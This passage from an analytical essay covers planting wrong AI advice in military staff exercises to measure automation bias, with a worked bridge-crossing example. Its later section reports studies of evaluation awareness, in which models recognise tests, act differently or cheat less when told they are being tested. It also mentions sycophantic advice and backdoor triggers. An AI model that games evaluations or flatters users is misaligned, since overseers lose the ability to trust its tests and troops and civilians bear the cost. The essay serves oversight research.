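The experiments on how people respond to advice tested individuals, and the trials that involved teams did not measure how they responded to wrong advice. Results from individuals don't easily predict how a headquarters will perform. If a targeting system recommends a building that is really a clinic, the intelligence officer may miss the mistake and the legal adviser may catch it, or each may assume that the other has checked. Skitka's pairs of students did no better than students working alone, and each member of a staff of 40 has many more people to rely on.

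A staff also works under rules that don't apply to an individual answering a survey. Kahn and colleagues note that standard procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An officer who then followed bad advice would be obeying the procedure, and the fault would lie with whoever wrote it. The researchers suggest studying this in team-based laboratory experiments.

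In 2003 the Patriot air defence system was involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn trace the accidents to a chain of human and machine failures. An automated aid made an error, and the crews' organisation had an established practice of leaving the system in its automated settings. Teaching each operator to understand AI better might not have prevented the deaths if that practice had stayed the same.

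No armed force seems to have published an account of an exercise in which organisers deliberately gave a staff wrong AI advice and recorded whether the staff caught it. Some may have run one in private. A headquarters that accepted eight of ten false recommendations would have good reason to keep the result secret, since an enemy who knew it would have a strong incentive to tamper with the system's data.

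## Writing a scripted AI error, and what it cannot imitate

Organisers who want to plant wrong AI advice in an exercise have no published example to copy, so they have to design the error themselves. They first have to decide where in the system to put it.

### Where the error can enter

An AI planning tool reads data, produces an answer and displays it on a screen. Organisers can introduce an error at any of these steps, or reuse a mistake the tool has already made.

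The most natural method is to change the data. The organisers leave an old road report in the database, and the tool works out its own wrong answer from it. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists poor or poisoned operational data among the main risks of military decision-support tools, so errors of this kind are realistic. The tool's answers to follow-up questions will usually fit the false data too. But the organisers can't be sure the tool will produce the intended error, because it may detect a contradiction between two reports and give the right answer. If it produces the error in 80 percent of runs, the chance that five staffs will all receive it is only about 33 percent.

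Exercise control can instead write the wrong answer in the tool's usual format, so that every staff gets the same words. This becomes difficult when an officer types a question, because a member of the white cell then has to reply within seconds in the tool's style. If the live tool replies instead, its answer may contradict the script.

The tool's answer can also be right while the screen misrepresents it. The screen might show 94 percent confidence when the tool calculated 54, or colour a dangerous route green. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist, proposes experiments on how confidence scores, ranked lists and colours affect soldiers' decisions. Organisers can repeat such an error exactly if they can edit the display. But if most staffs miss it, the army may need to improve the screen more than the training.

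Finally, organisers can take a real mistake from the tool's records and show it to a new staff. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology recommends in *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025) that the US military keep a central repository of AI incidents. This would be a good source of real errors, but the Defense Department was then still working out how to document incidents. Organisers would usually have to change names and times to fit the exercise, and each change could introduce a contradiction.

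| Method | Realism | Repeatability | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old or false data | High | Low, unless the tool always gives the same answer | Low |
| Written answer | Depends on the author | High | High, until someone asks a question |
| Misleading screen | High, if the real screen could have the same fault | High | High |
| Real past mistake | High | High, if the organisers saved the answer | Medium, because the mistake has to fit the scenario |

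It is probably best to use a real AI error as the script. Before the exercise, the organisers run the tool on false data until it makes a suitable mistake. They save that answer and the tool's replies to the questions officers are most likely to ask, then show the saved version to every staff.

### Types of error and the evidence against them

A staff needs different evidence to catch different types of error.

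| Type of error | Example | Evidence that would let a staff catch it |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | The tool reports that a battalion has 40 working tanks, but it has 14 | The battalion's own morning report |
| Wrong calculation | The tool allows three hours for 90 km at 20 km an hour | The distance and speed, which give four and a half hours |
| Stale data | The tool uses yesterday's map of a minefield | The date of the map and a newer report |
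| Unjustified confidence | The tool is 96 percent sure that a blurred shape is a missile launcher | The picture, and the tool's record with similar pictures |
| Wrong ranking | The tool puts the fastest route first, but the commander asked for the safest | The commander's written priorities |
| Missing option | The tool leaves out a usable road | A road map that doesn't come from the tool |

A wrong calculation is the easiest error to catch if the screen shows the distance and speed, because an officer can redo the calculation. Stale data is harder to catch, since every statement may have been true when someone entered it. CSET advises commanders to ask how often a system updates its data, and an observer could listen for that question.

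Unjustified confidence is hard to grade because the tool may still be right. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that image classifiers can give wrong answers with high confidence. If the picture is too blurred to support 96 percent confidence, the expected action should be to get a second picture, not to reject the identification.

Before scripting a wrong ranking, the organisers should ask experienced officers to rank the plans without seeing the tool's answer. Otherwise they may mistake good advice for bad, as the researchers did with Casablanca in the pilot experiment.

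The scripted error should usually include a reason for the wrong advice. CSET reports that language models can make up justifications that match what users expect, and that research has found such explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. An officer who is convinced by the tool's reason has still not checked the advice.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe a related problem, sycophancy, in which a system gives its users the answer they want. For example, it might understate the likely civilian harm from a strike when an accurate estimate would complicate the mission. Organisers can imitate this by having the tool recommend whatever the commander has already said he prefers. But if nobody objects, the organisers won't know whether the staff trusted the tool or were afraid to contradict the commander.

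### A constructed example

In this constructed example, the false information comes from a planning tool's old data, not from a person's report as in the earlier bridge inject. Thirty ammunition trucks have to reach an artillery battalion across a river by 19:00. They will leave their depot at 14:00 and drive at 20 km an hour. At 13:00 the tool ranks three plans:

1. Take the mill bridge, a 50 km route, and arrive at 16:30.
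2. Take the highway bridge, a 90 km route, and arrive at 18:30.
3. Take the ferry, a 60 km route, and arrive at 20:20, because the ferry crossings add 3 hours and 20 minutes.

An air strike destroyed the mill bridge at 11:20, but the tool's bridge data dates from 06:00. If the staff accepts the first plan, the trucks will reach the destroyed bridge, 35 km from the depot, at 15:45. If they then have to return to the depot and take the highway route, they will arrive at 22:00.

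The organisers also write a matched case in which the same advice is correct.

| | Wrong advice | Matched correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inject, sent to the operations section at 13:00 | The three plans in the order above, with the note "Bridge data: 06:00" | The same |
| Ground truth | The strike destroyed the centre span at 11:20 | The strike missed, and the bridge is open |
| Independent evidence | Engineer patrol's report in the engineer log, timed 11:40: centre span down | Engineer patrol's report in the engineer log, timed 11:40: no damage, trucks can cross |
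| Expected action before 14:00 | Compare the advice with the engineer log and choose the highway bridge | Compare the advice with the engineer log and choose the mill bridge |
| Result if the staff accepts the advice unchecked | Trucks arrive at 22:00, three hours late | Trucks arrive at 16:30 |
| Result if the staff takes the highway bridge without checking | Trucks arrive at 18:30, on time | Trucks arrive at 18:30, two hours later than necessary |

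It is realistic for the tool to lack the engineer report. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that much of the information such tools need exists only in individual units, often in slides or spreadsheets. They list the condition of the route network among the data an ammunition-supply tool would need.

The "06:00" on the screen is a reason to check, but it doesn't show that the bridge is down, because seven-hour-old information about a bridge is usually still right. Both versions include the time so that participants can't tell from it whether the bridge is down.

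If an officer asks the tool whether the mill bridge is open, the saved reply should be "Open as of 06:00". The grader should not count this as an independent check, because the officer has only consulted the same data again.

The staff gets credit for a catch if someone finds the engineer report and the operations section changes the route before 14:00. It gets no credit if the warning never reaches operations, or if the staff takes the highway bridge only because it never trusts the tool. In the matched case, the staff gets full credit if it reads the engineer report and then accepts the tool's advice.

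Because no staff can do both versions of the same crossing, the organisers write a second crossing with different names and distances. Each staff gets wrong advice at one crossing and correct advice at the other, and half the staffs get the wrong advice first. A staff that chose between the two bridges by tossing a coin would be right both times a quarter of the time, so the grader also needs a record of what people looked at.

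### The option that never appears

The organisers can change this example so that the tool leaves out an option. Suppose the tool now has current data on the mill bridge, but a database error marks the highway bridge as closed. The tool removes closed routes before ranking the rest, so it displays only two plans: take the ferry and arrive at 20:20, or wait for engineers to build a temporary bridge and arrive at 23:00.

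Every statement on the screen is true. The staff could check the distances, the ferry's capacity and the engineers' building time without finding a mistake, and would conclude that the trucks will be late. The screen would look the same if the highway bridge really were closed, so checking the screen can't reveal whether the tool left out a good plan. To find that out, someone has to look at a road map, or list the crossings before opening the tool.

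Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that this is a general danger of military AI. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a targeting system that highlights one building and filters out the alternatives. The commander thinks he is choosing, but he can only approve or reject the building on the screen.

Talbert saw something similar in an exercise where his team played the enemy and used AI to monitor a hotel's cameras. A man from the opposing team left by a side exit with his head down and in a simple disguise, and the system gave that camera's footage a low priority. After another sensor suggested that he had gone, an analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised his uneven walk. Talbert offers this as an illustration, not proof, but it fits the bridge example because the clue came from outside the system's list of likely matches.

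A staff that has a road map but doesn't look at it is letting the tool replace its own search, which is a form of automation bias. Talbert says the problem is not automation bias, which he defines more narrowly as giving too much weight to one of several visible options. His distinction matters more when the staff has no map or no time to use one. More scepticism won't help them then, and he is right that military doctrine should require systems to show alternatives. An inject is fair only if the staff can reach a source that shows the missing option.

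One of Talbert's remedies is to hide the tool's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgement. This might reduce the influence of a misleading score, but it wouldn't help the analyst notice the missing highway bridge, because the analyst would still start from the tool's list. Organisers could ask half the staffs to list possible crossings before they see the tool's plans, and check whether those staffs notice the missing bridge more often than the others.

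### What a script can't imitate

A script contains only errors that its writers thought of. Military planners will easily think of an error about a destroyed bridge, but perhaps not of a tool that confuses two villages with the same name. Incident records help, and so would running the tool on data from old exercises and keeping its mistakes, but both methods leave out mistakes that nobody noticed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that AI failures keep changing as developers adopt new techniques, so a list of errors soon goes out of date. Rosen and Anderson-Samways raise the possibility that an enemy might tamper with a model so that it works normally until a particular trigger appears. Exercise control can write the resulting bad advice, but it can't predict what trigger the enemy would choose.

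Long experience of good advice is also hard for an exercise to reproduce. According to Kahn and colleagues, crews of the Patriot air defence system had come to trust it without question before the friendly-fire accidents of 2003, partly because it had done well in the 1991 Gulf War. If a tool gives 30 correct recommendations a day, a staff will see 1,260 in six weeks but only 120 in a four-day exercise.

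The best answer is to let the staff use the tool in their ordinary work for several weeks and plant the error towards the end. Trust may sometimes build faster than that. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, wrote after testing its Autopilot that he had become so comfortable with it he drove past exits while absorbed in emails and calls. Nobody knows how long headquarters staff take to become that comfortable with a planning tool.

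Exercises may also deliver advice too slowly. A real system might produce 500 recommendations a day, far more than exercise writers can script. Organisers could let the live tool produce most of them and add, say, two scripted errors. But if 3 percent of the tool's own recommendations are wrong, the staff will also receive about 15 unplanned errors a day, and someone would have to check all 500 recommendations to grade the staff fairly. Organisers can reproduce fatigue more easily than a realistic flow of advice, and Hay suggests comparing sleep-deprived units with rested ones.

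In operations, several sources may repeat one model's mistake. A route planner, a map and a written intelligence summary might all use the same database or the same language model. If three sources are each wrong 5 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in about one case in 8,000. If they all copy one source with that error rate, all three will be wrong in one case in 20. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco fear that officers will do less cross-checking because they believe the AI "already cross-checks everything".

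Organisers can script a shared mistake by putting the same error into all three products and leaving the correct information in the engineer log. But they have to know which products share a source, and headquarters may not know this. For the inject to be fair, they also have to leave some contrary evidence, which may not exist in a real operation.

Developers will also update the model after the exercise. A staff that caught errors from the spring version may miss the subtler ones in the autumn version, so the old catch rate may not apply, though checking the engineer log before sending trucks to a bridge will remain a good habit. Car makers already send out driver-assistance updates with written notes, and drivers don't have to pass an exam on the changes. CSET recommends certifying military units frequently, if not continuously, which would at least let organisers repeat a few injects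 after each update.

### An AI that detects the test

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". This ability could affect a military exercise that uses a live model, because the model may give different advice in the exercise than it would in an operation.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a study of training AI models not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from users. Across 26 types of test, the training cut the rate of covert actions from 13.0 to 0.4 percent in one OpenAI model, o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in another, o4-mini. But the models also became more likely to say they were being tested, with the rate rising from 2.3 to 4.5 percent in o3 and from 0.9 to 5.5 percent in o4-mini. The researchers thought the models' greater awareness of their situation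 probably explained part of the improvement.

The problem has grown since then. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model so often said it was being tested. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI reports that each generation of its models is better at detecting tests. Stronger models more easily notice artificial data and inconsistent replies from simulated tools, both of which are common in military exercises. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.

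A model's output is an imperfect measure of what it detects. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Apollo found stated awareness of being tested in 16 percent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43 percent in a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests or mentioned them less often. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's 2026 risk report allows that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

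Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar real work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The test measured whether a model respects warnings encountered during a task. Models succeeded in 61 percent of attempts when they correctly guessed this purpose, but in only 23 percent when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because some took the warning for a trick. Telling the models the test's purpose made a significant difference, but telling them only that they were in a test did not. The test cases matched the real work only roughly.

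A more recent model may change its behavior just because it is told that it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and compared the models on a single task, so it is weak evidence about how either would behave as a planning tool.

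These results are a serious problem for organisers who want to know how often the AI gives bad advice. The model might recognise an exercise by its invented country, unusually tidy data or the exercise markings on each message. It might then look harder for contradictions, or treat a true warning as part of the test, so its error rate could be higher or lower than in a real operation. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how easily models recognise a given test, which could help organisers find the most obvious giveaways.

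A test of the staff can avoid most of this problem. If exercise control writes the advice about the mill bridge, or shows a saved answer, the live model can't change it. The organisers can then count how many staffs catch the error, whatever the live model would have done. They still have to keep the live model from answering follow-up questions about the planted advice, because its answers might contain a correction or a comment that the situation looks like an exercise. If the live model produces the rest of the advice, that advice may be unusually good or bad, which could affect how much the staff trusts the tool.

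The staff's catch rate can't show how much harm the AI will do in an operation. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 recommendations, 3 percent of them wrong, and the staff misses 40 percent of the errors. The staff will act on 12 wrong recommendations. If the AI detects that it is in an exercise and gets only 1 percent wrong there, the organisers will predict four instead of 12, even if they have measured the staff's catch rate perfectly.

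### Proposals for training military users

Most published proposals for training people to use military AI don't include planted errors. CSET recommends that operators train and qualify on each system, with rigorous examinations for those whose work involves lethal decisions. It also recommends that commanders certify units frequently and appoint officers responsible for AI safety. The examinations could include wrong advice, but CSET doesn't ask for it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also recommend training and certification but don't suggest planting errors.

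In their memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Anderson-Samways want operators, commanders and technical staff to learn how AI systems fail. They also propose testing the systems in simulated "military ranges". Those tests would be used to detect bad behaviour by the AI rather than officers' failure to notice it, and the researchers would have to account for evaluation awareness, the AI's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

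Hay's article for the Modern War Institute comes closest to proposing scripted AI errors. He wants the Army to use AI in its combat training centres and wargames, and to prepare units for times when AI output is unavailable, manipulated or wrong. He compares this to practising with a map and compass in case GPS fails. He doesn't say that organisers should script the wrong output, but units can't reliably practise with incorrect advice unless someone includes it deliberately. The GPS comparison fits an unavailable tool better than a wrong one, because soldiers usually notice when GPS stops working.

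Lauren Kahn, who led the study of West Point cadets, argues that armed forces are better able than most organisations to shape how people use AI, through testing, doctrine and rigorous training. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025), she warns that merely putting a person in charge of a machine creates a false sense of security, but she doesn't propose planted errors.

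Teaching people about AI failures is worthwhile but probably not enough, since students who learned about automation bias still made many errors. The 1991 training manual for the Navy's Aegis system warned sailors that the equipment for identifying aircraft might be faulty. Sailors who read such a warning learn what could go wrong, but they also need practice noticing a wrong identification among many correct ones.

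Armed forces already run joint exercises that could provide that practice. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* describes these exercises as testbeds for AI tools. In Talisman Sabre 2025, for example, allied forces used a system that combined sensor data to help people make decisions. Organisers could add a wrong recommendation and a matched correct one to such an exercise, using saved answers and a few supporting reports.
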